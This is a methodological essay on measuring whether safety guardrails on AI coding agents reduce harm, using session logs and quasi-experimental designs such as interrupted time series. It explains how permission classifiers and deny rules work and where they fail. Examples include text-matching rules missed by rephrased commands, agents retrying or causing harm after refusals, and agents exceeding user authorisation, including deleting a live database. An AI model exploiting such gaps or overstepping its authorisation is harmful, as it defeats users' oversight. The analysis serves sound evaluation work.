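# Estimating the effect of a safety guardrail on deployed AI agents from session logs

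## What does it mean to say that a guardrail reduced harm?

A guardrail is any rule, filter, classifier or permission check added to stop an AI agent from doing harm. Companies often add guardrails to agents already in use, sometimes within days of an accident, and then watch whether recorded incidents fall. A fall alone does not show that the guardrail worked, because the agent, its users and their tasks all change over the same weeks. Estimating how much of the fall the guardrail caused is a problem in impact evaluation, a field developed to evaluate public programmes and laws. When a change was not assigned at random, evaluators use quasi-experiments, which estimate its causal effect from when or where the change was made.

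### What an agent does and what its log contains

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a system that plans and acts towards goals in complex surroundings with little human input. In practice, a language model runs in a loop. It reads the task and produces a step, which usually calls a tool such as a shell, a file editor or a web search. The model then receives the result and produces the next step, and this repeats until the task is complete or the run reaches a limit on time, steps or cost. Coding agents can read repositories, run commands, and edit or delete files.

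A session is one recorded run of an agent on a user's task, with its messages, tool calls and results. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, says that an organisation can export events for the user's prompt, each request to the model, each decision to allow or refuse a tool call, and each tool result. Every event carries the session's identifier. OpenAI (2026) lists much the same events for its coding agent, Codex, along with the connections that a network filter allowed or blocked.

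The Claude Code log omits the text of prompts and commands by default, so an analyst may know that a shell command ran without knowing what it deleted. When a call is refused, the log contains a decision event but no result event, and it cannot show what the command would have done because the command never ran.

### How guardrails differ

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on agent safety, treats guardrails as monitors that check each proposed action and can stop it, alter it or refer it to a person. Guardrails in working products take several forms, and the form affects what appears in the log.

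The simplest form of guardrail blocks actions. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule that names a whole tool removes that tool from the agent's view, so the agent never tries to use it and the log contains no refusals. A narrower rule, such as one against the deletion command `rm`, leaves the tool in place and blocks each matching call. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) credits access control with eliminating entire categories of action. But Anthropic warns that rules that match on text cover the way the agent usually writes a command and miss the same program run in another form.

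Other guardrails refuse the call and let the agent try again. *Sapien* (2026), a system that generates a new policy for each task, returns denials to the agent so that the user doesn't have to handle them. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can also send corrective feedback, such as a note that a required parameter is missing, and the agent then revises its plan and retries up to a set limit. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a refusal comes back with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and the user decides. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of how many harms were prevented, because the agent may go on to finish the job safely or do the same damage by another route.

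A guardrail can also ask the user for permission every time. Its effect then depends on how closely the user reads the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

Some guardrails only add an instruction. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* observes that an agent told never to email customer data without approval is less likely to do so, but nothing stops the call if the agent makes it anyway. Auto mode has a probe of this kind, which scans what tools return and attaches a warning when a file or web page looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. The warning doesn't block any action, so if it works, the log contains fewer bad attempts but no record of the ones it prevented.

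### The outcome nobody observes

To say that a guardrail reduced harm is to compare what happened with the counterfactual: what would have happened in the same period without the guardrail. Statisticians write the comparison as two potential outcomes. Let Y(1) be the number of harmful actions in a session with the guardrail on, and Y(0) the number in that same session with it off. The guardrail's effect on the session is

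Y(1) − Y(0)

which is negative when the guardrail prevents harm. Each session runs once, so the log can contain one of these numbers but never both.

An experiment by Anthropic gives an idea of what seeing both would be like. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Approving it ran nothing dangerous. The auto mode classifier judged the same commands. Testers blocked 143 of them and the classifier blocked 937. Since every command received both verdicts, the disagreements can be counted directly. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. But these are only verdicts on planted commands, so they don't show how often an agent attempts such a command in ordinary work or what it does after a refusal.

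Whether a guardrail reduced harm also depends on what would have been in place without it. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, auto mode missed 17%. Anthropic calls this a substantial improvement for people who had been running the agent with no permission checks, and arguably a step backwards for people who had been carefully reviewing every action. The same classifier can therefore reduce harm relative to one counterfactual and increase it relative to the other. For a guardrail added to a live product, the natural counterfactual is the product with whatever checks it already had.

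### Three quantities to estimate

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. Claims about guardrails tend to run together three of them.

**The effect of availability** is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over all sessions that had access to the guardrail, including those in which it never activated and those whose users had turned it off. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on some plans in August 2026, users who had pinned a different default kept it, but their sessions still count towards the effect of the change. This is the effect a company needs to know to judge whether the release reduced harm, and the one that session logs are best suited to estimate.

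**The effect where the guardrail acts** is the same average over only those sessions in which it blocks, refuses, asks or warns. Such sessions can be a small minority. At Gusto, a payroll company that Anthropic names as a customer, about 10% of sessions included a denial. If the guardrail changes nothing in the remaining sessions, the two effects have a simple relation:

effect of availability = share of sessions where it acts × effect where it acts

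Suppose a guardrail acts in 2% of sessions, and making it available reduces harmful actions by 1 per 10,000 sessions. It acts in 200 of those 10,000 sessions, so the reduction where it acts is 1 per 200, or 50 per 10,000. This calculation fails if people behave differently once they know the guardrail is there, for example by leaving the agent alone with longer and riskier jobs.

Estimating the effect in sessions where the guardrail acts is also difficult. Before the guardrail was deployed, nobody marked the sessions in which it would have acted, so there is no ready comparison group. Comparing sessions where it acted with sessions where it did not is even worse, because a guardrail acts mostly when the agent has just attempted something dangerous, so one that worked well could look harmful.

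**The amount of legitimate work blocked** needs its own estimate, because a guardrail that refused every call would reduce harm to zero. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, says that stricter rules at run time reduce catastrophic risk but may block harmless work. In Anthropic's auto mode, the fast first filter alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions and miss 6.6% of overreaching ones. Adding a slower second check lowered the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of overreaching actions missed to 17%.

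The burden a guardrail places on users also depends on the counterfactual. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer for Codex and gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for 720 of them. The reviewer denied 7, and after 4 of those denials the agent continued by a safer path, which left 3 interruptions. The reviewer therefore saved users several hundred interruptions compared with manual approval, though its 7 denials are an added burden compared with a product that has no checks.

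### Why companies rarely assign guardrails at random

Random assignment makes it possible to estimate the missing outcome for a group. If a company flipped a coin for each customer and turned on the guardrail only when it landed heads, the two groups would otherwise differ only by chance, even in ways nobody recorded. Apart from chance, the harm rate in the group without the guardrail would then match the rate the other group would have had without it.

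Without random assignment, the groups may have differed from the start. Anthropic graded real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. Of the sessions under manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode was not yet the default for customers, so users or their administrators had mostly chosen it, and those who chose it may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and the pipeline may not flag the same share in each mode. The gap is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but it does not measure how much.

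Urgency is one reason companies don't randomly assign which customers get a guardrail. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, during a declared freeze on changes. The Stack quotes Replit's chief executive describing work through the weekend to start separating development databases from live ones for all customers. Few companies in that position would withhold the protection from half their customers for three months to get an unbiased estimate of its effect.

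The same goes, more slowly, for any guardrail that its makers believe in, because withholding protection from paying users is hard to justify to them afterwards. Colleagues' agents also share repositories, clusters and databases, so an unprotected session can destroy the work of a protected one. Administrators often set controls for a whole organisation. Garner Health, another customer that Anthropic names, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Randomisation is usually technically feasible, since OpenAI already tests different Codex settings by team and user group, and a company can often randomise part of a rollout even when it cannot randomise all of it.

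At most companies, the available evidence comes from a guardrail reaching different groups at different times. Auto mode became the default on Claude Code's Team plan on 14 August 2026 but stayed optional on Enterprise, to give administrators time to review the change. Anthropic's documentation shows that later versions of the software made it the default on every plan, so for a while one group had the guardrail by default and a similar group did not.

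### A worked example

In an invented case with the same structure, a company sells a coding agent on a Team plan and an Enterprise plan, each with 50,000 sessions a week. At the start of week 13, the company switches on a guardrail for Team but not for Enterprise. Analysts count unauthorised destructive actions, such as deleting a database that the user never asked the agent to touch, in the 12 weeks before the change and the 12 weeks after it. Each plan has 600,000 sessions in each period.

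| Plan | Weeks | Guardrail | Destructive actions | Rate per 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 1–12 | No | 240 | 4.0 |
| Team | 13–24 | Yes | 108 | 1.8 |
| Enterprise | 1–12 | No | 180 | 3.0 |
| Enterprise | 13–24 | No | 144 | 2.4 |

In the weekly figures, the Team rate was already falling by 0.1 a week before week 13, and the Enterprise rate by 0.05 a week.

The naive estimate subtracts Team's later rate from its earlier one: 4.0 − 1.8 = 2.2 fewer destructive actions per 10,000 sessions, a fall of 55%. To see what that assumes, let R be the rate Team would have had in weeks 13 to 24 if the guardrail had never arrived. The observed change then splits in two:

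1.8 − 4.0 = (1.8 − R) + (R − 4.0)

The first bracket is the effect of making the guardrail available, and the second is the change that would have happened anyway. The logs show only their sum, −2.2. The naive estimate assumes that R is 4.0, which attributes the whole change to the guardrail.

That is hard to believe here, because Team's rate was already falling before anyone changed the agent, and Enterprise's fell by a fifth with no guardrail. Both facts suggest that R was below 4.0 and that the guardrail reduced the rate by less than 55%. But if Team's users had begun to give the agent riskier work in week 13, R might have been above 4.0, and the naive figure would be too low. This reasoning also assumes that analysts counted the same things as destructive in both periods.

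The main quasi-experimental designs differ in how they estimate R. An interrupted time series extends Team's trend from weeks 1 to 12 and compares it with what happened afterward. Difference-in-differences assumes that Team would have changed as Enterprise did without the guardrail, and subtracts Enterprise's change from Team's. A synthetic control compares Team with a weighted average of several agents or products without the guardrail, with weights chosen so that the average matches Team's record before week 13.

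## Does the guardrail change what the logs count as harm?

Every method of estimating R assumes that analysts counted the same things as harm before and after the guardrail was added. A guardrail can break that assumption by accident, because it adds refusals and retries to the log, changes how long sessions last, and often comes with new software that records or grades what the agent does. Recorded harm can then rise even though real damage fell, or drop when real damage hasn't changed.

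### Attempted, blocked and executed harm

An agent attempts harm when it issues a call that would do damage if it ran. Blocked harm is an attempt that the guardrail stopped, and executed harm is one that ran and did the damage. Without a guardrail, nearly every attempt runs, so counting dangerous calls also counts damage. With one, attempts can rise while damage falls, mainly because agents retry after being blocked. In *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for computer-use agents, the agent may propose up to three actions from the same state if the guardrail keeps blocking them, so one plan to delete a file can add three attempts to the log.

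Suppose that in each of 100 sessions, an agent sets out to delete a database that nobody asked it to touch. With no guardrail, it issues 100 calls and deletes 100 databases. A guardrail that stops nine in ten such calls blocks 90 and misses 10. After 30 of the refusals the agent finds a safe path, and after the other 60 it tries again. The guardrail blocks 54 of these second attempts and misses 6. The agent gives up after the 54 blocked attempts.

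| | No guardrail | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent sets out to delete | 100 | 100 |
| Attempted deletions | 100 | 160 |
| Blocked deletions | 0 | 144 |
| Executed deletions | 100 | 16 |

Attempted deletions rose by 60% while executed deletions fell by 84%, so an analyst who counted attempts would conclude that the guardrail had made the agent worse. A rule that hides the deletion tool would distort the count the other way, because it would remove attempts from the log even if the agent did the same damage with another tool.

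A count of blocked calls also overstates the harm prevented when many of the calls were legitimate. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, compares the calls that two guardrails blocked in 1,242 harmless episodes with the calls each task authorised. Tool-Guard blocked 32 calls, none of them authorised. Policy-Guard, which holds a call until the agent completes steps such as getting explicit confirmation, blocked 374 calls, of which 322 (86%) were authorised. Of those 322, 175 went through later in the episode and 147 never did.

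To measure damage, analysts need to look for executed harm in the agent's actions. Task completion is a bad substitute because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a pass-or-fail score is the same whether a coding agent fails through a small syntax error or by deleting an entire branch of a code repository. When they tested customer-service agents on simulated airline bookings, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on completing tasks reliably. But simulated users talked GPT-4 Turbo into giving credits, refunds or upgrades against the airline's policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

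Task outcomes can even make a guardrail look harmful when it reduces unsafe behavior. *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) compared 300 runs of a coding agent that was given safety instructions with 300 runs without them. With the instructions, the share of runs containing an abnormal action, such as an unsafe command or an edit outside the task, fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. The share in which the agent completed all the legitimate work also fell, from 49.0% to 42.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. A company that used unfinished work as its measure of harm would have seen harm rise slightly.

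### When in the session the harm happened

The log also needs to record when the harm happened. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a company can learn from its existing logs about a guardrail it has not yet switched on. Its example is a toy session of four calls, all of which ran. A monitor, a second model that scores the risk of each call, gave them 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A gate that ends the session at the first score above 0.94 would have stopped the third call.

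Suppose the log records only that harm occurred at some point in the session. The gate would have prevented harm caused by the fourth call but acted too late to prevent harm caused by the second. The log looks the same in both cases, so collecting more sessions logged this way cannot show how much harm the gate would prevent.

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of this gap with an agent running shell commands in an isolated test environment. From 300 logged sessions, they calculated a certified harm ceiling, which is a 95% confidence upper bound on the probability of harm per session if the gate were on. The ceiling was 6.4% when the log recorded harm at each step. Without that field it was 15.9%, because they had to count 37 sessions as harmful instead of 12. In a repeat with 1,000 sessions, the ceiling was 5.1% with the field and 11.1% without it. For a stronger agent, the figures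 were 25.3% and 35.3%.

Analysts can sometimes reconstruct the timing. In a second environment, which simulated airline bookings, the agent's calls fully determined the state of the database, so Zhao and colleagues reran their checker on those calls and recovered the timing in all 1,200 sessions. A company would struggle to do the same with commands that ran months ago on a customer's live system, particularly if its log omits their text. Other fields mattered less in these tests, because the researchers could recompute the monitor's scores and never needed a record of the gate's decisions.

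For a guardrail that is already running, timing also lets us see what happens after a refusal. Zhao and colleagues tested two gates that let the agent try again. Treating each refusal as the end of the session gave harm rates of 24.5% and 10.0%, but the rates in live runs were 28.8% and 16.5%. The difference is harm that the agents did after a refusal, which we couldn't see in a log without timing.

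### Harm per session, per call or per user

A count of executed harm has to be divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which harm could occur. In the worked example, exposure was the number of sessions. Tool calls and active users are the usual alternatives, and a guardrail can change all three measures.

In that example, the Team plan began with 20 destructive actions a week in 50,000 sessions, or 4.0 per 10,000. A guardrail that prevents none of these actions can still change the rate by changing the number of sessions. If it ends a session after repeated refusals, as Anthropic's auto mode does when no user is present to ask, users may restart the unfinished work. With 55,000 weekly sessions, the same 20 actions give a rate of 3.6. If the guardrail instead replaces permission prompts, users may let the agent finish in one long session what used to take several. With 40,000 weekly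 sessions, the rate is 5.0.

Dividing by tool calls has a similar weakness, since retries and extra checks add calls. In Dai and Wang's experiment, the safety instructions raised the average from 21.8 calls per run to 22.7. That increase would lower harm per call by 4% even if the instructions prevented no harm.

The safest denominator for the effect of availability is the number of customers who had access on the day the guardrail arrived, because the guardrail cannot change that number. But harm per customer also depends on how much work each customer gives the agent. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes. Those users chose auto mode, so it may not have caused the whole increase. If it caused all of it, and harm per pull request fell by a fifth, harm per customer would stay the same (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). A company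 needs harm per customer to judge whether total damage fell, and harm per pull request to judge whether each piece of work became safer. Reporting both, along with the raw counts of sessions and calls, would let readers see whether the denominator changed.

### When the measuring instrument changes

Evaluators use the term "instrumentation" for a change in measurement that coincides with the change they are studying. The simplest case is new logging. A guardrail has to read a command to judge it, so the release that adds the guardrail may also be the first to store the command's text. Analysts can then recognise deletions that earlier logs showed only as unnamed shell commands. Recorded harm jumps in the week the guardrail arrives, which makes the guardrail look ineffective or even harmful.

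The opposite error is larger and easier to miss. It occurs when analysts count harm using the same classifier that blocks actions. Suppose an agent attempts 100 overreaching actions, and the classifier misses 17, the proportion auto mode missed in Anthropic's test, and blocks the other 83. Analysts would count 83 attempts, all blocked, and no executed harm, because the classifier had passed every action that ran. Measured harm would be zero however bad the classifier was. The count would also omit any damage from edits to files inside the user's project, which auto mode allows without a classifier check.

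*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest avoids this problem when it measures how often users see posts that break its rules. The models that enforce the rules help choose which posts to examine, but a separate model labels those posts.

That separate labeller can also change partway through, because many companies grade sessions with a language model (an LLM judge) and replace it when a newer version comes out. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, an upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. Analysts can't correct for this by assuming that newer judges are stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three judges score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen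 model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it wrote a different critique of each.

Changing the categories used to label faults can affect the recorded count as much as changing the model. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its LLM judge could mark only intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge's notes described 114 faults in how the agent handled carts and order confirmations, and it filed 113 of them under brand voice. If the company had introduced a category for confirmation faults in the same week as a guardrail against them, recorded confirmation faults would have risen sharply from almost zero even if the agent's behaviour had not changed.

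### Keeping the measure constant

The most direct remedy is to relabel the raw logs from the whole period with one grader, keeping its model, instructions and settings the same. The grader should be given only the fields that the company recorded both before and after the guardrail, or the new logging will still affect the result. Pinterest fixes the version of its labelling model where it can and relabels older data when its policies change. A company that relies on someone else's hosted model may lose access to it, as happened with one model version during the *LLM Judges as Raters* study. A model with downloadable weights is safer for a study that will last months.

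Even a frozen grader can make different mistakes before and after the guardrail is added, because the sessions look different. It might count a refused deletion as a real one, a mistake it could not make in sessions recorded before the guardrail. So people also need to label a random sample from each period by hand, ideally without knowing which period a session came from. Dai and Wang's reviewers could tell which runs had the safety instructions, because the instructions appeared in the record, so their expectations could have influenced the labels.

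Careful reviewers miss things as well. Zhang, Wang and Lei had two people label the same 80 conversations independently. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, but both found defects in only 8 of the same conversations. Having two people read each session and settle their disagreements is slow, but everything else is checked against the hand labels.

If a company has to change graders, it should run the old and new ones on the same sessions for a while. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a permanent version of this, in which the current grader regularly rescores a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. Because the items are fixed, any change in their scores must come from the grader. Zhang and Yang suggest making about 200 test calls before a switch and using the results to decide what to do. If all scores shift but stay in the same order, analysts can convert the old scale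 to the new one. If the order changes, they should rescore the old items. They should not use a grader that gives nearly everything the same score. For rare harms, the test set must include known harmful sessions, since 200 sessions drawn at random would probably contain none.

### Why halving rare harm can barely change the flag rate

Suppose that 1 session in 10,000 is truly harmful. A detector catches 80% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Write θ for the true rate of harm, r for the share of harmful sessions caught and f for the share of harmless sessions wrongly flagged. The share of all sessions flagged, p, is then

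p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Now let a guardrail halve the true harm.

| Per 10,000 sessions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Harmful sessions flagged | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| All flags | 10.8 | 10.4 |

Flags fall by about 4%, so the rate ratio (the later rate divided by the earlier one) comes out at 0.96 when the true ratio is 0.5. Almost all the distortion comes from false alarms. A detector that caught the same 80% of harmful sessions but never flagged a harmless one would show the full 50% fall. The example is not extreme, since *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses an LLM judge to estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000.

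If analysts know the detector's error rates, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to LLM judges. In the example, the estimator gives (0.00108 − 0.001) / (0.8 − 0.001), which is the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction once f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, and in this example f is more than nine-tenths of it.

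The correction is also most sensitive to errors in f there, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, p and f. If analysts believe that f is 0.09% when it is really 0.1%, they estimate 2.3 harmful sessions per 10,000, more than twice the truth. If they believe it is 0.11%, the estimate is negative. Measuring f more precisely than that requires a great deal of labelling. Among 100,000 harmless sessions checked by hand, the detector would wrongly flag about 100, and chance alone could easily make that 90 or 110. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when r − f is small. Here the estimate is useless even though r − f is large, at 0.8, because p − f is tiny.

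Comparing two periods helps a little. If r and f are the same in both, f drops out of the top of the formula when analysts subtract one estimate from the other:

change in θ = (change in p) / (r − f)

The fall of 0.4 flags per 10,000 then correctly implies a fall of 0.5 harmful sessions, even if nobody knows f precisely. But few companies could verify that f stayed constant enough for this calculation. If the guardrail did nothing and the false alarm rate fell from 0.1% to 0.096%, flags would fall by the same amount.

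When harm is this rare, it is usually better to have people read every flagged session. Over 12 weeks and 600,000 sessions, the detector would flag about 648 sessions, of which 48 would be harmful. After the guardrail is added, it would flag about 624, of which 24 would be harmful, so reviewers who read them all would see the number of harmful sessions halve. Kirgis and colleagues argue similarly, using the example of database deletions, that false alarms are easy to weed out by hand when events are rare, so the detector should be tuned to miss as few events as possible. LLM judges seem suited to that role. When Kirgis and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for faulty tasks in a benchmark of 50, it found 23 of the 25 faulty ones and wrongly flagged 12 others.

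Reading the flagged sessions does not show what the detector missed, and the comparison still requires it to miss the same share of harmful sessions in both periods. Checking this with a simple random sample would take a lot of labelling, because 10,000 sessions would contain about one harmful session. Pinterest samples risky items more often and gives each a smaller weight in the estimate. At the same labelling cost, this raised the share of violations in its samples by 6 to 11 times.

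Some way of finding missed harm is essential when a detector flags nothing. In one batch of 100 test conversations with the food-ordering agent, the automatic pass/fail check flagged none, but human review confirmed 23 defects. When p is zero, the correction gives zero or a negative number regardless of the error rates. Zhang and colleagues conclude that only independent human labels can then bound the true rate.

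## Can the history of a single agent serve as its own comparison?

In an interrupted time series, analysts extend the agent's earlier trend past the date the guardrail was introduced and treat the difference between the projected and observed rates as the guardrail's effect. The design doesn't require a second group of users, so a company can use it even when everyone got the guardrail on the same day.

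Methodologists disagree about how far to trust an interrupted time series from a single group. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in the standard textbook *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, rank interrupted time series among the most powerful quasi-experimental designs, especially when analysts add further checks. Linden, in *Challenges to validity in single-group interrupted time series analysis*, argues that a single series may be no better than a simple before-and-after comparison. Much depends on whether anything else changed when the guardrail was introduced, and deployed AI agents usually undergo other changes at the same time.

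### Projecting the earlier trend

In the worked example, the Team plan averaged 4.0 destructive actions per 10,000 sessions in weeks 1 to 12, and its rate was falling by 0.1 a week. The middle of weeks 13 to 24 comes 12 weeks after the middle of weeks 1 to 12, so a straight line gives an expected rate of

4.0 − (12 × 0.1) = 2.8

This estimates R, Team's rate without the guardrail. The observed rate was 1.8, so the guardrail's estimated effect is 1.0 fewer destructive actions per 10,000 sessions, or 36%. The naive estimate was a drop of 2.2, or 55%, but more than half of that drop continued the earlier trend.

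An earlier trend can also hide part of an effect. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016), a widely used tutorial, examines Italy's January 2005 ban on smoking in public places. In its data, hospital admissions for acute coronary events, such as heart attacks, fell from 10,378 in 2004 to 9,802 in 2005, or just under 6%. But the admission rate had been rising before the ban, and the tutorial's model estimated an 11% reduction compared with a continuation of that rise.

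### The regression model

Analysts usually fit the trend and the effect together in a segmented regression, which allows the line to jump and to change slope when the guardrail arrives. For counts of harmful events, the model is

log(expected events in week t) = log(sessions in week t) + β₀ + β₁t + β₂X + β₃(t − 13)X

Here t is the week number, and X is 0 before the guardrail and 1 from week 13 onward. Because the coefficients are on a log scale, raising e to the power of a coefficient gives a rate or a rate ratio.

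- **Exposure**, log(sessions), makes the model describe a rate. If sessions double and nothing else changes, expected events double.
- **Baseline**, β₀, sets the height of the line. The rate that the trend implies for week 0 is e^β₀.
- **Trend**, β₁, is the change that was already under way. Each week, the rate multiplies by e^β₁, which for Team is about 0.975, a fall of 2.5% a week.
- **Change in level**, β₂, is the immediate effect. The rate ratio in week 13, comparing the rate with the guardrail to the projected rate without it, is e^β₂.
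- **Change in slope**, β₃, shows whether the effect grows or fades. The rate ratio multiplies by e^β₃ in each later week, so a value below 1 means that the guardrail's benefit is growing.

Suppose e^β₂ is 0.8 and e^β₃ is 0.98. The guardrail then cuts harm by 20% in week 13, and by week 24 the rate ratio is 0.8 × 0.98¹¹ = 0.64, a cut of 36%. The tutorial fits the model with Poisson regression. The standard errors from this method are often too small for real logs, because counts vary more than the model allows and neighbouring weeks resemble each other.

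The (t − 13) in the last term is easy to get wrong. The tutorial originally multiplied X by t alone, and Lopez Bernal and colleagues published a corrigendum in 2020. *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses* (Wang, Nonzee and colleagues, 2024) shows that both versions fit the same lines before and after the guardrail, but the uncorrected β₂ measures the gap between those lines at week 0, before the guardrail existed. If a guardrail does nothing in week 13 and then lowers the rate by a further 2% each week, the uncorrected β₂ would be 0.26, which an analyst could misread as an immediate 30% rise in harm. *Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2024) found this mistake in 15 of 153 studies of drug use.

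Starting the clock one period too early causes a smaller error. nickchk's *Textbooks (Including Mine) Are a Little Wrong about Interrupted Time Series* simulates a sudden 10-percentage-point rise in unemployment, followed by a steep curve. With the clock at zero in the last month before the rise, the level coefficient was 10.7, because the model extended the steep curve back by a month.

### How the assumed trend changes the answer

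The straight line assumes a trend for Team that falls by the same amount every week, while the regression model assumes one that falls by the same percentage. Other trends are possible. For example, users might have learned to give clearer instructions by week 12 and then stopped improving.

| Assumed trend without the guardrail | Expected rate, weeks 13–24 | Estimated effect | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
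| Stays at the average for weeks 1–12 | 4.0 | −2.2 | 55% |
| Levels off at its week 12 value | 3.45 | −1.65 | 48% |
| Falls by 2.5% a week | 2.96 | −1.16 | 39% |
| Falls by 0.1 a week | 2.8 | −1.0 | 36% |

The data from before the guardrail cannot show which trend is right. In weeks 1 to 12, the constant-amount and constant-percentage trends never differ by more than 0.03 destructive actions per 10,000 sessions. Team had about 20 destructive actions a week, so chance alone would move the weekly rate by far more than that, and the slope is also uncertain.

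Knowing that the outcome is a rate helps more, because a rate cannot be negative and the straight line falls below zero after reaching it in week 47. *A Methodological Framework for Model Selection in Interrupted Time Series Studies* (Lopez Bernal, Soumerai and Gasparrini, 2018) advises analysts to anticipate such floors, for instance by using a logarithmic scale. The floor at zero favours the constant-percentage trend for a long projection. Over 12 weeks, the choice between these two trends matters less than whether the decline would have continued at all.

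### Choices to make before seeing the results

Many trends and effect shapes are plausible, so an analyst who tries several can usually find one that shows a benefit. Lopez Bernal, Soumerai and Gasparrini demonstrate this with data from Wales, which they had used as a comparison for a 2012 health reform in England. Wales had no such reform, so a correct analysis would show no effect. They found no effect with the model they would have chosen from their knowledge of the policy, a gradual change after a one-year transition, but the model that fitted the data best showed a highly significant fall in both level and slope.

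Analysts should therefore base the assumed shape of the effect on how the guardrail works. A guardrail that blocks a command should act as soon as it is turned on, which suggests a change in level. One that depends on administrators writing their own rules should act gradually, which suggests a change in slope. If agents or users are likely to find ways around the guardrail, analysts can allow for an immediate fall followed by a slow rise. Including both a level and a slope term by default is risky, because if the change is split between two small effects in the same direction, each can look like chance. Even so, 139 of the 153 drug studies included both terms, and only 21 explained their choice of model.

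Analysts should exclude the weeks in which only some users had the guardrail. If it comes with a software update that users install during weeks 13 and 14, those weeks mix protected and unprotected sessions. Analysts should set the excluded period from installation records, since choosing it from the harm figures would let them drop inconvenient weeks. If the rollout is long, they may also have to choose which date to treat as the start. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025), a study of an AI writing feature, dated the change from the start of testing with some users, because waiting for the full launch would have left a six-month gap in the series. The researchers expected a change in slope if the testing had expanded gradually.

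**Extending the earlier series further back** makes the trend more precise, but the older weeks may describe an agent that worked differently. For the English reform, hospital data going back to 2007 showed no significant effect on visits to specialists, while data starting in April 2010 showed a clear increase. The shorter series was better because a classification problem had made the earlier counts unreliable. Similarly, the data in a guardrail study should start after the last logging change that analysts cannot undo by relabelling the sessions.

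**Weekday and seasonal patterns** need terms in the model if the data are detailed enough to show them. Daily counts need a term for each day of the week, but weekly totals don't, because they remove weekday patterns. Yearly patterns are harder to model, because 24 weeks of logs can't show what normally happens at the end of December. Dividing by the number of sessions doesn't remove the holiday effect, since professional users may take time off while hobbyists keep working, and the two groups' tasks carry different risks. The tutorial recommends seasonal terms, but a company needs at least a year of earlier logs to estimate them.

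Analysts can write down all these choices, and a few alternatives they will also report, before the guardrail is switched on. If the estimate stays close to 36% under every reasonable alternative, it is probably not an artifact of the choice of model.

### The Connecticut speeding crackdown

A well-known example of this design's limits comes from road safety. In 1955, traffic accidents killed 324 people in Connecticut, the most in any year of that decade. Two days before Christmas, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their licence for 30 days on a first offence and 60 days on a second. In 1956, 284 people died. Ribicoff credited the programme with saving 40 lives, a reduction of 12.3%, and called it "definitely worthwhile".

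*The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (Campbell and Ross, 1968) examines the state's traffic deaths from 1951 to 1959. The crackdown was real, since licence suspensions for speeding rose from 231 in the first half of 1955 to 5,398 in the first half of 1956. But deaths had always moved up and down. The fall after the crackdown was the largest in the series, but only slightly larger than the falls in 1952, 1954 and 1958, and less than half the size of the rise just before it.

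That rise was the main problem. Campbell and Ross thought it plausible that the high toll in 1955 had caused the crackdown. If so, the toll would probably have fallen in 1956 whatever the governor did, because of regression to the mean. When a measure varies partly by chance, an extreme value tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

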